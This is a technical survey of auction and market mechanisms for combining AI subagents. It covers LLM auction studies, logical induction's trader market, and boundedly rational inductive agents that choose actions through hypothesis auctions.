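The PPO markets did worse than the low-compute model in both tasks. Gemp and colleagues explain that PPO compares each profit with an average of recent profits. When competition gets tougher, a subagent that bids higher and still loses earns zero, which is below its average, so PPO lowers the next bid when it should raise it. PPO can also treat a win at a higher price as a failure, because the profit is smaller than before. The auction rules were the same in both markets, so a sound payment rule does not ensure good behaviour if the subagents learn badly.

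Much of the coordination also came from a central assessor, a language model that rates every subagent from 0 to 10 before each auction. A subagent's bid depends only on its rating and on whether it already owns the task, so it essentially has to learn how much each rating is worth. In the News Market, the assessor's prompt tells it to rate the answer-writing subagent 0 or 1 while facts are missing, and 8 to 10 once they are all there. The order of searching first and writing afterwards therefore came largely from the prompt. The single models had no such assessor, and the reported comparisons do not include a simple rule that gives control to the highest-rated subagent, so it is hard to tell how much the auction itself contributed.

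The assessor accounted for nearly half the market's cost in the News Market and about 94% in HotpotQA. Gemp and colleagues list their reliance on the assessor as a limitation.

Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, is a closer test of the auction. Some subagents proposed solutions, others checked or revised them, and one could submit the current answer. The answer was revised again only if a subagent bid more to revise it than the submitter bid to stop. The market solved 74.8% of the problems with an average of 0.28 revisions. A model prompted to decide when to revise solved 72.6% with an average of 0.24, and always revising twice solved 71.8%. The market's advantage is small but statistically significant. The market also used an assessor, here to score the candidate solutions.

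### Honest but mistaken bids

An honest bid can still be wrong if the bidder misjudges its chance of success, as language models often do. In *MarketBench*, models bid for programming tasks by naming the lowest payment at which they expect to break even, given a $2 penalty for failure. Ignoring the cost of computation, a model with a probability $p$ of success should bid $2(1-p)/p$ dollars.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview both solved 80.6% of the tasks, and the formula gives a bid of $0.48 for that success rate. But GPT-5.2 estimated its chances at 63.2% on average, which corresponds to a bid of $1.16, more than the simulated buyer would ever pay. Gemini estimated its chances at 92.9%, which corresponds to $0.15. As a result, GPT-5.2 won 5.4% of its auctions and Gemini won 84.6%. The auction was truthful, meaning that neither model could have gained by knowingly misstating its costs or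 chances.

### How much a first-price auction loses

Economists measure the loss from uneven bid shading with the price of anarchy, the lowest ratio of the value achieved in equilibrium to the best achievable value. For a single first-price auction, this ratio is about 63%, or about 86.5% if the bidders' values are statistically independent.

Trivedi and colleagues show that close competition improves the guarantee. If at least two bidders always value the prize at a fraction $\alpha$ of the average top value or more, the auction achieves at least

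$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{e}\right) + \frac{\alpha}{e}$$

of the best possible value. With $\alpha$ at one half, this comes to about 82%. The reasoning is that the runner-up keeps the winning bid from falling below the floor, so only the value above the floor is at risk.

They then simulated auctions among 110 language models for more than 30,000 prompts, using records of which prompts each model had answered correctly. The auction achieved 99.2% of the best possible value, and 98.8% when they looked for an especially bad equilibrium. Sending every prompt to the best single model achieved 78.1%, and choosing the best model for each of 20 types of prompt achieved 89.4%. The auction did better because a specialist that was good at certain prompts could outbid the usual leader on them. In this simulation, each bidder received an estimate of its own chances based on similar prompts, so the bidders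 did not have the self-assessment problem found in MarketBench.

Uneven competition caused larger losses. In a group of four similar models, the winner shaded its bid by 12.3% on average and the auction lost 0.4% of the possible value. With one strong model and three weak ones, shading rose to 29.1% and the loss to 5.1%. Replacing one of the weak models with a second strong one reduced the loss to 0.8%.

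These figures are for single auctions, in which a low bid does no harm as long as the right bidder wins. In a chain of auctions, each winning bid is also the previous winner's income. If control changes hands three times and each buyer shades its bid by 12.3%, about 67% of the final reward reaches the first seller. If each buyer shades by 29.1%, only 36% does. A first seller whose costs equal half the final reward would survive in the first case and go broke in the second, even though its work is worth paying for in both.

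Trivedi and colleagues suggest that the market's operator could enter its own model and bid that model's full value, which would set a minimum price even for a lone buyer. A designer who owns all the subagents can use clones instead.

### Subagents with different goals

The theorem about Q-values applies to subagents that serve a single stream of reward. The charging subagent gains from a clean floor only because it can sell control to the cleaning subagent. If each subagent has its own goal and there is no resale, the highest bid comes from the subagent that values control most, and giving it control may not be best overall.

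Shabadi and Mallik built an agent of this kind in *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (2026). A simulated robot in a cat shelter has one subagent for each hungry cat, and cats leave if they wait too long. The subagents bid to control the robot for the next few steps. They lose points when they bid, but no one else receives those points. Without this penalty, every subagent overbid and the robot performed worse.

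Each subagent's incentive to win is its control gain, the difference between what it expects if it wins control and what it expects if it loses. When only the winner pays, Shabadi and Mallik prove that the subagent with the largest control gain wins in any equilibrium without randomised bids, provided its lead is big enough. When everyone pays, subagents randomise their bids in equilibrium, and one with a gain of 10 beats its closest rival, with a gain of 8, only 60% of the time.

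Making every bidder pay worked better in practice than making only the winner pay, although it has the weaker guarantee. In the cat shelter, the score was the number of cats fed minus the number that left. It averaged 72.5 when everyone paid and 49.4 when only the winner did. A single PPO policy scored 51.8 when its rewards gave extra weight to urgent cats, and below zero in the three versions without that weighting. In a harder version of the shelter with a battery to keep charged, the auction in which everyone paid fed more high-priority cats than PPO and let the battery run out far less often. In one of the two Atari games also tested, most bids were zero and control was close to random, but the auction still beat PPO. This suggests that dividing up the goals helped more there than the bidding did.

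Shabadi and Mallik acknowledge that the most urgent subagent can win when it should not. Suppose the subagent for a cat alone in one corner has a control gain of 5, while the subagents for four cats in the opposite corner have gains of 2 each. The robot heads for the single cat, even though the other four gains add up to 8. Shabadi and Mallik plan to let groups of subagents combine their urgency, for example through majority voting.

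## How does logical induction turn competing traders into one set of beliefs?

Logical induction is a belief market in which the subagents are traders that bet on mathematical statements rather than bid for control. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues designed it in *Logical Induction* (2016) for a kind of uncertainty that standard probability theory doesn't allow.

### Uncertainty about mathematics

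Someone may be unsure what a computer program will output because they don't know its input, which might depend on a coin toss they did not see. They may also be unsure because they know both the program and its input but have not had time to work out the result. This second kind of uncertainty is called logical uncertainty. For example, someone may not know whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, but they can find out by calculation alone.

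In probability theory, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. In standard logic, any statement implies a true one, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7. Anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain of the digit. The same argument applies to every mathematical truth, so a reasoner who follows the rules of probability perfectly must already know them all.

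The usual argument for obeying the rules of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. But a bookmaker who has calculated the digit can also take money from anyone who hasn't. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require only that no bookmaker with limited computing time can win an unlimited amount from a reasoner while risking a limited amount.

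### Shares, traders and exploitation

In the logical induction market, a share in a statement pays 1 coin if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The price of a share on day $n$ is the reasoner's probability for the statement on that day. A "day" is a round of calculation, and later rounds can use more computing time. A theorem prover slowly adds to a public list of proved statements, and the reasoner aims to price statements accurately before the prover gets to them.

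A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy each day. The strategy specifies how many shares of each statement to buy or sell at any given prices. Buying three shares of one statement at 0.4 coins each and selling two of another at 0.3 costs a net 0.6 coins. A trader can make money without estimating whether a statement is true. For example, it can compare the price of a statement with the price of its double negation, then buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one.

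Traders face two restrictions. They must be efficient, meaning that each trader produces its strategy for day $n$ in time that grows no faster than some polynomial in $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. Their strategies must also be continuous, meaning that a tiny change in prices can cause only a tiny change in the order. For example, a trader can't buy a whole share at any price below 0.5 and sell a whole share at any price above it. Its order has to change gradually from buying to selling, passing through zero on the way.

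The simplest rule would pay shareholders when the prover proves their statement. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, point out that prices would then measure the chance that a statement is proved, not the chance that it is true. If neither a statement nor its negation has a proof, shares in both would be worthless, though their probabilities should add up to 1.

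Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings in every plausible world. A plausible world is an assignment of true or false to each statement that follows the rules of "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with everything the prover has published so far. Suppose a trader buys 10 shares of one statement at 0.2 and 10 of another at 0.3, for a total of 5 coins. If the prover then shows that at least one of the two is true, the shares are worth at least 10 coins in every plausible world. The trader has gained at least 5 coins, even if the prover never settles which statement is true.

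A trader exploits the market if its possible gains are unlimited but its possible losses are not. Formally, let $T_i$ be its trade on day $i$, including the cash it pays or receives, and let $\mathbb{W}(\cdot)$ be the value of its holdings in world $\mathbb{W}$. The trader exploits the market if the set

$$\left\{\, \mathbb{W}\Bigl(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Bigr) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ \mathbb{W} \text{ plausible on day } n \right\}$$

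has a lower bound but no upper bound. For example, suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.5 forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 20, the trader has risked at most 10 coins, and from then on it gains half a coin every day.

The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market. A market that meets the criterion is a logical inductor.

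### A price worked by hand

Suppose two traders are betting on one statement. At price $p$, the first wants to buy $3(0.9 - p)$ shares and the second wants to buy $1(0.3 - p)$, where a negative number means selling. The market clears when the two orders cancel out:

$$3(0.9 - p) + 1(0.3 - p) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{2.7 + 0.3}{4} = 0.75.$$

At this price the first trader buys 0.45 shares from the second for 0.3375 coins. If the statement proves true, the shares pay 0.45 coins, so the first trader gains 0.1125 and the second loses the same amount. If it proves false, the first trader loses its 0.3375 coins to the second.

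The price is the average of 0.9 and 0.3 with weights of 3 and 1, as in linear pooling. But in a market, a trader's losses can reduce its weight. Suppose the second trader can lose no more than 0.2 coins in total, the first has plenty of money, and they bet in the same way on three similar statements. All three are true, and the prover settles each one before trading in the next begins.

| Statement | Second trader's budget | Price | Shares it sells | Its loss |
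|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2000 | 0.750 | 0.450 | 0.1125 |
| Second | 0.0875 | 0.772 | 0.384 | 0.0875 |
| Third | 0 | 0.900 | 0 | 0 |

On the second statement, the second trader's usual order could lose more than the 0.0875 coins it has left, so it has to sell fewer shares, and the price rises to 0.772. By the third statement, the second trader has no money, and the price is the first trader's 0.9.

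The first trader has gained 0.2 coins by then, but this doesn't directly affect the price because the trader's order formula is unchanged. Past gains matter only to a trader whose strategy calls for larger bets than its original budget could cover. Under Kelly betting, by contrast, stakes grow with wealth, and wealth shares change as Bayesian probabilities do.

### MarketMaker

Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm for building a logical inductor has three parts. The first, MarketMaker, takes a single trader's strategy for the day and finds prices at which that trader can make almost no money. That trader can be a combination of many others, like the two in the example.

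With many statements, MarketMaker can't work out one price at a time, because an order for one statement may depend on the price of another. The proof that suitable prices exist uses a function that adjusts a whole list of trial prices at once. If $V(\phi)$ is the trial price of statement $\phi$ and $T(V)[\phi]$ is the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, the adjusted price is

$$\text{fix}(V)(\phi) = \max\bigl(0,\ \min(1,\ V(\phi) + T(V)[\phi])\bigr).$$

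In the two-trader example, a trial price of 0.7 produces a combined order of 0.2 shares, so the adjusted price is 0.9. A trial price of 0.75 produces no net order, so the price stays at 0.75.

Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that such an unchanging point exists. According to the theorem, any continuous function from a cube to itself leaves at least one point where it was, however many dimensions the cube has. Lists of prices between 0 and 1 form such a cube, and the function is continuous because the trading strategies are. For each statement, the trader at the unchanging point either places no net order, buys at a price of 1 or sells at a price of 0, so it cannot make a profit.

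The theorem doesn't provide a way to find these prices. MarketMaker therefore tries one list of fractions after another until it finds prices close enough to the fixed point that the trader can gain at most $2^{-n}$ coins on day $n$, in any world. The trader's total profit then stays below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 coin.

### Budgeter and TradingFirm

The second part, Budgeter, limits a trader's losses to a budget of $b$ coins. It leaves the trader's orders unchanged if they could not lose more than the budget in any plausible world. Otherwise, it scales them down, as it did for the second trader in the example. If the trader's original orders could have lost the whole budget, Budgeter permanently blocks its trades starting the next day. This is stricter than ordinary bankruptcy, because a possible loss is enough, even if the bet later turns out well.

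The third part, TradingFirm, combines all efficient traders into one. It lists every pairing of a program with a polynomial time limit and runs each program for the time allowed. A program that doesn't produce a valid strategy in time makes no trade that day. Every efficient trader appears on this list, and the $k$th trader starts trading on day $k$.

TradingFirm can't know in advance how large a budget each trader needs, so it includes a copy of every trader with every whole-number budget. It multiplies the orders of each copy by a fixed weight:

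$$\text{TradingFirm}_n = \sum_{k}\sum_{b} 2^{-k-b}\,\text{Budgeter}_n(b, T^k),$$

where $T^k$ is trader number $k$. The sum looks infinite, but only the first $n$ traders are active on day $n$, and all copies of a trader with large enough budgets place the same orders. The weights shrink so quickly that if every copy lost its whole budget, the combined loss would be only 2 coins.

Each day, TradingFirm combines the traders' strategies and MarketMaker sets prices for the combination. Traders earlier in the list start with more influence. After that, the influence of each copy of a trader depends on its orders and whether it has stayed within its budget.

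### Why no efficient trader can exploit the market

Suppose trader 10 exploits the market, so that its gains are unlimited but its losses never reach 3 coins. Budgeter then never interferes with the copy that has a budget of 3, so that copy's gains are unlimited too. The copy has a weight of only $2^{-13}$, or 1/8,192, but all the other copies together can lose at most 2 coins, so TradingFirm's gains would also be unlimited. MarketMaker keeps TradingFirm's total gain below 1 coin, so trader 10 cannot exploit the market. The same argument applies to every efficient trader.

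The proof also limits how much trader 10 can win. Its gains, multiplied by 1/8,192, can't exceed 3 coins, enough to cover the other copies' losses and still bring TradingFirm to its limit of 1. Trader 10 could therefore win up to 24,576 coins. For trader 100 with the same budget, the limit is about $3 \times 10^{31}$. The market must eventually correct an error that trader 100 can detect, but this argument allows an enormous number of profitable bets first.

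### What the prices get right

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many properties from the criterion alone, usually by describing a trader that would exploit any market that lacked the property. For instance, every price eventually settles. If a price kept swinging between 0.4 and 0.6, a trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at the next high, making 0.2 coins each time.

The settled prices are also coherent, meaning they obey the laws of probability. Provable statements have a price of 1, and if two statements are mutually exclusive, the price of "one or the other" is the sum of their prices. If a statement and its negation settled at 0.4 and 0.5, a trader could buy both for 0.9 every day and be sure to get 1 back.

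Logical induction's prices can become accurate before proofs are found, whereas a much simpler program could get provable statements right eventually by waiting for their proofs. Suppose a program quickly generates an endless series of true statements with ever longer proofs. The price of the $n$th statement on day $n$ approaches 1, no matter how long the prover will take to reach that statement's proof. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough earlier ones.

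Prices can also reflect relationships between statements before anyone knows which are true. If a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the prices of the three possible outputs for the $n$th input add up to nearly 1 by day $n$, even if running the program on that input would take far longer. If no efficient method can predict distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 0.1.

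Logical inductors are calibrated in a limited sense. If the market prices infinitely many statements in a series at about 0.8, and the fraction of these that are true approaches a limit, that limit is about 0.8. But the fraction may never settle. For example, the next billion statements might all depend on whether one unpredictable digit is even. The right price for each is 0.5, yet they will be either all true or all false. In such cases the theorem guarantees only that the fraction keeps coming back to about the market price.

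If a statement has neither a proof nor a disproof, its price doesn't settle at 0 or 1. If the price fell towards 0, a trader could buy one share for less than 1/2 a coin, another for less than 1/4, another for less than 1/8, and so on. The trader would spend less than 1 coin in total on an unlimited number of shares, and there would always be a plausible world in which every share paid out.

The prices also show a form of self-trust. On average, the market's current price for a statement matches its current estimate of the statement's future price. On the condition that the future price will be above 0.95, the market's current probability for the statement is roughly at least 0.95, even if the statement seems unlikely without that condition. Kurt Gödel and others showed that strong forms of self-trust are impossible for formal proof systems. Logical induction avoids this obstacle by using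 probabilities instead of proofs, though the guarantee needs an exception for statements about the market's own prices.

### The 80 per cent sentence

Arithmetic can express statements about computer programs, including the program that sets the prices, so it can express a statement equivalent to "the price of this statement on day $n$ will be below 0.8". If the price that day is 0.6, the statement is true and a share is worth 1 coin, so traders should buy. If the price is 0.9, the statement is false and they should sell.

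Traders' strategies are continuous, so a trader that buys at 0.79 and sells at 0.81 neither buys nor sells at some price in between. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 0.8, no price would clear the market. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for a series of such statements, one for each day, the price on day $n$ approaches 0.8 as $n$ grows.

The price ends up so close to 0.8 that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on. To any efficient test, it looks 80% likely to be just below 0.8 and 20% likely to be at or just above it. If it looked more than 80% likely to be below, traders would buy and push the price up. The statement is still either true or false, and anyone who calculates the day's price precisely enough can find out which.

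Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks how likely you think this claim is: "At 10 tomorrow morning, you will be less than 80% sure that this claim is true." As you become confident that the claim is true, you have reason to think it false, and as you become confident that it is false, you have reason to think it true, so your confidence moves towards 80%.

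A similar statement, that its own future price will be below 0.5, shows why self-trust needs an exception. The statement's current probability is close to 0 given a future price of exactly 0.5, because the statement must then be false. Its current probability is about 0.5 given only that the future price will be very close to 0.5.

### Limits of the design

Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical, because it runs an ever-growing list of programs and finds prices by brute force. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, an ideal method that weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity, which no computer can do in full. Solomonoff's theory resembles practical methods that combine the predictions of many models, and they hope logical induction will lead to practical methods too. They suggest using a small set of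 fast traders in a narrow field and finding the prices with standard approximation methods, but they did not test this.

The guarantees also concern only the long run. If someone set every price to 0 on day 23 and then restored the original prices, the market would still satisfy the criterion. No general method can calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could compute, for any provable statement, a day after which its price stays above any chosen level below 1. Checking prices after that day, while also searching for a proof, would then reveal whether any given statement is provable. No program can determine that for every statement in a theory that includes ordinary arithmetic.

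The reasons for a price may be hard to find even when the price is good. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, acknowledge that their algorithm's belief updates are not very transparent. A price can change because of many small trades by programs that nobody designed.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh raise three further objections. First, the market treats "some number has this property" as a single unit, without using its connection to statements about particular numbers. Second, it settles bets using one formal theory, so it gives no reason to trust that theory. They would prefer a market in which theories earn trust by making money. Third, it is hard to extend beyond formal logic. Garrabrant and colleagues had suggested that traders could also bet on the pixels of a webcam image, but Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh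 reply that such a market still wouldn't use the structure of general claims.

Paying out on larger and larger finite checks does not solve the first problem, because a false claim can pass every finite check. For example, the claim that there is a largest number is false, but it holds for the numbers up to 100 and up to any other limit.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose turning each share into a position in a game. The owner of a share in "some number has this property" can choose a finite set of numbers and exchange it for a share in "some number in this set has this property". For a claim about all numbers, the opponent chooses the set. The game continues until it reaches a claim that someone can check directly. A trader's price depends partly on whether the trader can find good examples, so the price may differ from the trader's probability that the claim is true. Pallavi Sudhir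 and Tran-Thanh prove that no computable payment rule of the ordinary kind can avoid this problem for all such claims.

A logical inductor does not choose actions, which is its most important limitation for building an agent. It also doesn't choose what to think about, so a user can't direct it to concentrate on one conjecture. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) discusses two programs that can read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. One of them, called FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. A logical inductor could provide a probability of cooperation before anyone finds a proof, but the program would still need a separate rule for acting on that probability, such as an auction in which hypotheses bid to choose the action.

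## How can hypotheses that promise rewards compete to make decisions?

A logical inductor can choose between options by letting its traders bet on the reward each would bring, then taking the option with the highest expected reward. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) showed that a rich trader can keep such an agent choosing a worse option. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between 5 and 10, and its reward is a tenth of the number it takes. The market cancels all bets about the option the agent did not take. One trader holds most of the money and bets that taking 10 would bring nothing. The agent takes 5 and earns 0.5, as the trader predicted. The market cancels the trader's false bets on 10, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same in every later round. The market still meets the logical induction criterion, because nobody can profit from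 a cancelled bet.

The agent could sometimes choose at random, so that bets on 10 occasionally count. Garrabrant objects that a random choice could be disastrous, and that it can also lead the agent to learn the wrong choice. Suppose the agent earns a little more for taking 10 but much more if the market predicts it will take 5. The market can't predict when a random choice will occur, so on those occasions taking 10 always earns slightly more. The agent learns to take 10 and loses the larger reward.

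Economists had met the same difficulty with human experts. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues observed that a decision maker can check only the forecasts for the action it chose, which gives experts a reason to steer the choice. They showed in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (2014) that getting honest forecasts for every action requires giving every action some chance of being chosen, but that a single expert can have good reason to honestly recommend the best action. Caspar Oesterheld says in the interview *How to do conceptual research* that he came to this work from logical induction and looked for a version without randomisation. The result was Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer's *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), in which the subagents recommend actions instead of pricing statements.

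### Promises and tests

In each round the agent chooses from a finite set of options, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't define what rewards the other options would have given. The subagents are programs called hypotheses. In every round, each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The designer decides which hypotheses to consider, for example all programs that run within a certain time limit.

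The theory places two requirements on the agent. One is no overestimation. If $e_t$ is the agent's estimate in round $t$ and $r_t$ is its reward, then the average

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (e_t - r_t)$$

must not stay above zero as the number of rounds $T$ grows. An agent could satisfy this by always estimating 0, however badly it chose.

The other requirement, coverage, rules that out. The agent rejects a hypothesis whenever the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate. It may do this a limited number of times without a reason. To keep doing it forever, it needs evidence from a test set $M$, a set of rounds in which it took the option that the hypothesis recommended. If $h_t$ is the promised reward, the hypothesis's empirical record after $T$ rounds is

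$$\sum_{t \in M,\; t \le T} (r_t - h_t).$$

The agent covers the hypothesis if it rejects the hypothesis only finitely often, or if the hypothesis's record in the rounds where the agent rejects it falls without limit. For example, if a hypothesis promises 0.9 and delivers 0.2 each time it is tested, its record falls by 0.7 with every test. An agent that never overestimates in the long run and covers every hypothesis under consideration is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA.

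Comparing the average rewards of hypotheses would be simpler, but the tests could be unfair. Suppose the options are numbers and the reward is the number chosen. A hypothesis that always recommends the largest number could have a poor average if the agent tested it only when all the numbers were small. With promises, the hypothesis can promise a reward equal to the largest number available each time, and its recommendation will always earn exactly that reward.

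### The auction

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build a BRIA with a first-price auction in every round:

1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or its whole wealth if that is less.
2. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends, and adopts the winning bid as its estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
4. Every hypothesis receives an allowance, whether it won or not.

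The payment leaves the market, whereas in the bucket brigade it goes to the previous winner. Each hypothesis starts with zero wealth, and a suitable allowance for hypothesis $i$ in round $t$ is $1/(t\,i^2)$ coins.

Suppose hypothesis 1 always promises a reward of 0.9, but its option yields 0.2. Hypothesis 2 promises 0.5, and its option yields 0.5. In round 1 neither has any money, and hypothesis 2 wins the tie.

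| Round | Boastful bid | Accurate bid | Winner | Reward | Boastful wealth after allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Accurate | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.50 | Boastful | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Boastful | 0.2 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.50 | Boastful | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.50 | Accurate | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 0.50 | Boastful | 0.2 | 0.37 |
| 7 | 0.37 | 0.50 | Accurate | 0.5 | 0.51 |

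From round 3 on, whenever the boastful hypothesis wins, it spends all its coins and gets back 0.2 coins. It then needs another 0.3 coins in allowances before it can win again. The allowance shrinks over time, so the waits get longer. Between rounds 1,000 and 10,000, it wins only about eight times.

Each hypothesis's allowances add up to an unlimited sum, so a hypothesis that stops winning eventually owns more than 1 coin, which is enough to back any promise. It then wins again as soon as it promises more than its rivals bid. If the sum were limited, a good hypothesis that was unlucky in its early tests could run out of money for good, and the agent would keep rejecting it because of a few bad results.

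The allowances also guarantee that the agent has enough evidence for its rejections. A rejected hypothesis must own less than 1 coin, because with 1 coin it could have bid its full promise. So if it has received 20 coins in allowances, it must have lost more than 19 in tests.

But the total allowance must grow slowly, because hypotheses can use allowances to pay for false promises. With a constant allowance of 0.1 coins per round, the boastful hypothesis would win at least one round in four forever. Under the formula above, the hypotheses together receive at most about 24 coins in allowances in the first million rounds. No hypothesis can go into debt, so total bids can't exceed total rewards by more than those 24 coins, an average of 0.000024 per round. Baum's rules for the Hayek machine forbid creating money like this, but here the amount created per round shrinks towards zero.

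The agent can add hypotheses gradually, so it only has to run a finite number at a time. It still needs somewhat more computing time than the hypotheses are allowed. If a hypothesis could work out the agent's choice within its time limit, it could always promise a reward of 1 and recommend a different option, and the agent would never test it.

### A digit of π and an adversarial offer

Suppose one option gives a certain reward of 0.6 and the other gives a reward equal to the $10^{100}$th binary digit of π. Standard Bayesian decision theory doesn't allow for logical uncertainty, so it can only recommend working out the digit, which is probably infeasible. Taking the 0.6 seems sensible if nobody can predict the digit better than chance.

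A BRIA learns this from a series of such choices, each with a new remote digit and a new sure payment. One hypothesis recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount, so its record is always zero and the agent can reject it only finitely often. Another recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the digits are unpredictable, its tests yield 0.5 on average and its record rises by about 0.01 per test, so the agent can't keep rejecting it either. The same is true of hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on.

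The agent's estimate must therefore approach at least the larger of 0.5 and the sure payment. Since the agent can't overestimate on average, it has to earn that much. If the sure payment alternates between 0.6 and 0.3, always taking it earns 0.45 on average and always taking the digit earns 0.5. To earn the required 0.55, the agent must take the sure payment when it is 0.6 and the digit when it is 0.3.

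In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, one option pays 0.5 for certain. The other pays 1 if running the agent's own program on this problem results in refusing that option, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew the value of both options would contradict itself. If it knew it would refuse the risky option, that option would be worth 1 and it should accept. If it knew it would accept, the option would be worth 0 and it should refuse. Oesterheld and Conitzer described an earlier version, with two boxes for sale, in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*.

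A BRIA avoids the contradiction because it doesn't need to estimate the value of an option it refuses. Whenever it accepts the risky option it gets 0, so any hypothesis that promises more than 0 for that option loses money. A hypothesis that promises 0.5 for the sure payment is always correct. The agent therefore takes the sure payment in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

### Guaranteed average rewards

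The argument about the sure payment extends to any case where a fast program can find an option in each round that is certain to pay at least some known amount. A BRIA's average reward will then eventually be at least the average of those amounts. This protects it against Dutch books in the limit, provided it can always find a safe option. But because the guarantee only covers average reward, a BRIA may keep accepting bad bets forever, as long as they become rare enough.

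A similar guarantee holds for random payoffs. If an option's payoffs are independent draws with means that a fast program can calculate, the agent will earn at least those means on average. This also holds for payoffs that are fixed but look random, meaning that no method within the agent's computing limits can pick out rounds where the average differs from the stated mean. The agent thus learns to treat a remote digit of π like a coin toss, though it may start with very different estimates.

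Researchers often judge learning programs by regret, the difference between what they earned and what a better choice would have earned. Oesterheld and colleagues reject this standard because it can favour agents that earn less. In one of their examples, option A pays 0.25 plus half the probability that the agent chooses A. Option B pays the same as A plus a quarter of that probability. An agent that always chooses A earns 0.75 but has a regret of 0.25, since B would have paid 1. An agent that always chooses B has no regret but earns only 0.25.

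This is a version of Newcomb's problem, in which the payoffs depend on a prediction of the agent's choice. A BRIA learns to choose A because hypotheses that recommend A can accurately promise higher rewards. Philosophers disagree about whether that choice is rational. Causal decision theorists object that the prediction is already fixed when the agent chooses, and that B gives a higher payoff than A whatever the prediction was.

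### Games between agents

Two BRIAs can also play a game against each other, each treating the other's choice as part of its environment. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 0.9 and the other earns 0. Defecting earns a player more whatever the other does, and guarantees it at least 0.2.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove what economists call a folk theorem. For any pattern of play in which both players earn more on average than they could guarantee themselves with a single fixed choice, there are two BRIAs whose play settles arbitrarily close to that pattern. Conversely, any BRIA that considers at least the simplest hypotheses earns at least its guaranteed amount on average. Mutual cooperation is therefore possible, whereas the standard learning methods the paper cites for comparison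 always end in defection.

The proof relies on how the agents choose their tests. Suppose both agents estimate their reward at 0.5 and cooperate in nearly every round, earning 0.6. In rare rounds, one agent tests hypotheses that recommend defecting and promise more than 0.5, and the other defects in those rounds too. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 for defecting then earns only 0.2, so its record falls by 0.7 each time. The agent can reject it forever, even though defecting in an ordinary round would have earned 0.9.

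The theorem shows that cooperation is compatible with the criterion. It doesn't show that cooperation is likely or that agents running the auction would learn it, because the proof uses two specially built agents whose tests are coordinated. The same construction supports many other outcomes, including very unequal ones.

### Only one step ahead

A BRIA tries to maximise the reward of the current round, regardless of the effect on later rounds. This is a serious restriction for a household robot. Charging the battery brings no immediate reward, so an accurate hypothesis can't promise any reward for it. A hypothesis that recommends exploring and promises a reward of 0.1 will outbid it, even if a full battery would let the robot earn 0.9 in the next round. In the bucket brigade, the cleaning subagent would pay the charging subagent for the charged battery, but a BRIA's auction doesn't allow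 resale.

One possible extension is to sell a whole plan for a single payment, so that other hypotheses can't interrupt it halfway. But it is unclear whether the owner should have to sell if another hypothesis later offers more. If the owner can refuse, a rich hypothesis could buy up long periods cheaply and keep its rivals out.

Forced sales cause a different problem. Suppose a plan will pay 0.9 if a coin lands heads and 0.3 if it lands tails, an average of 0.6. A hypothesis buys it for 0.6 before the toss. If the coin lands heads, a newcomer forces a sale for slightly more than 0.6. If it lands tails, nobody makes an offer, and the owner gets 0.3. The owner can expect only about 0.45, so it can't afford to bid 0.6, and a plan with a sure payoff of 0.5 will win instead. The owner could protect itself by naming a new price after every event, but it would have to track many details that didn't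 matter to its original decision.

### Compared with a market in statements

The auction solves Garrabrant's problem with 5 and 10. If the agent keeps taking 5, a hypothesis that promises a reward of 1 for taking 10 will eventually have enough money to win. Taking 10 then delivers the promised 1, so the agent can't keep rejecting that hypothesis. A rich hypothesis that is pessimistic about 10 can't prevent this test, because the auction offers no way to bet against an option. The pessimist can only recommend another option and promise more for it.

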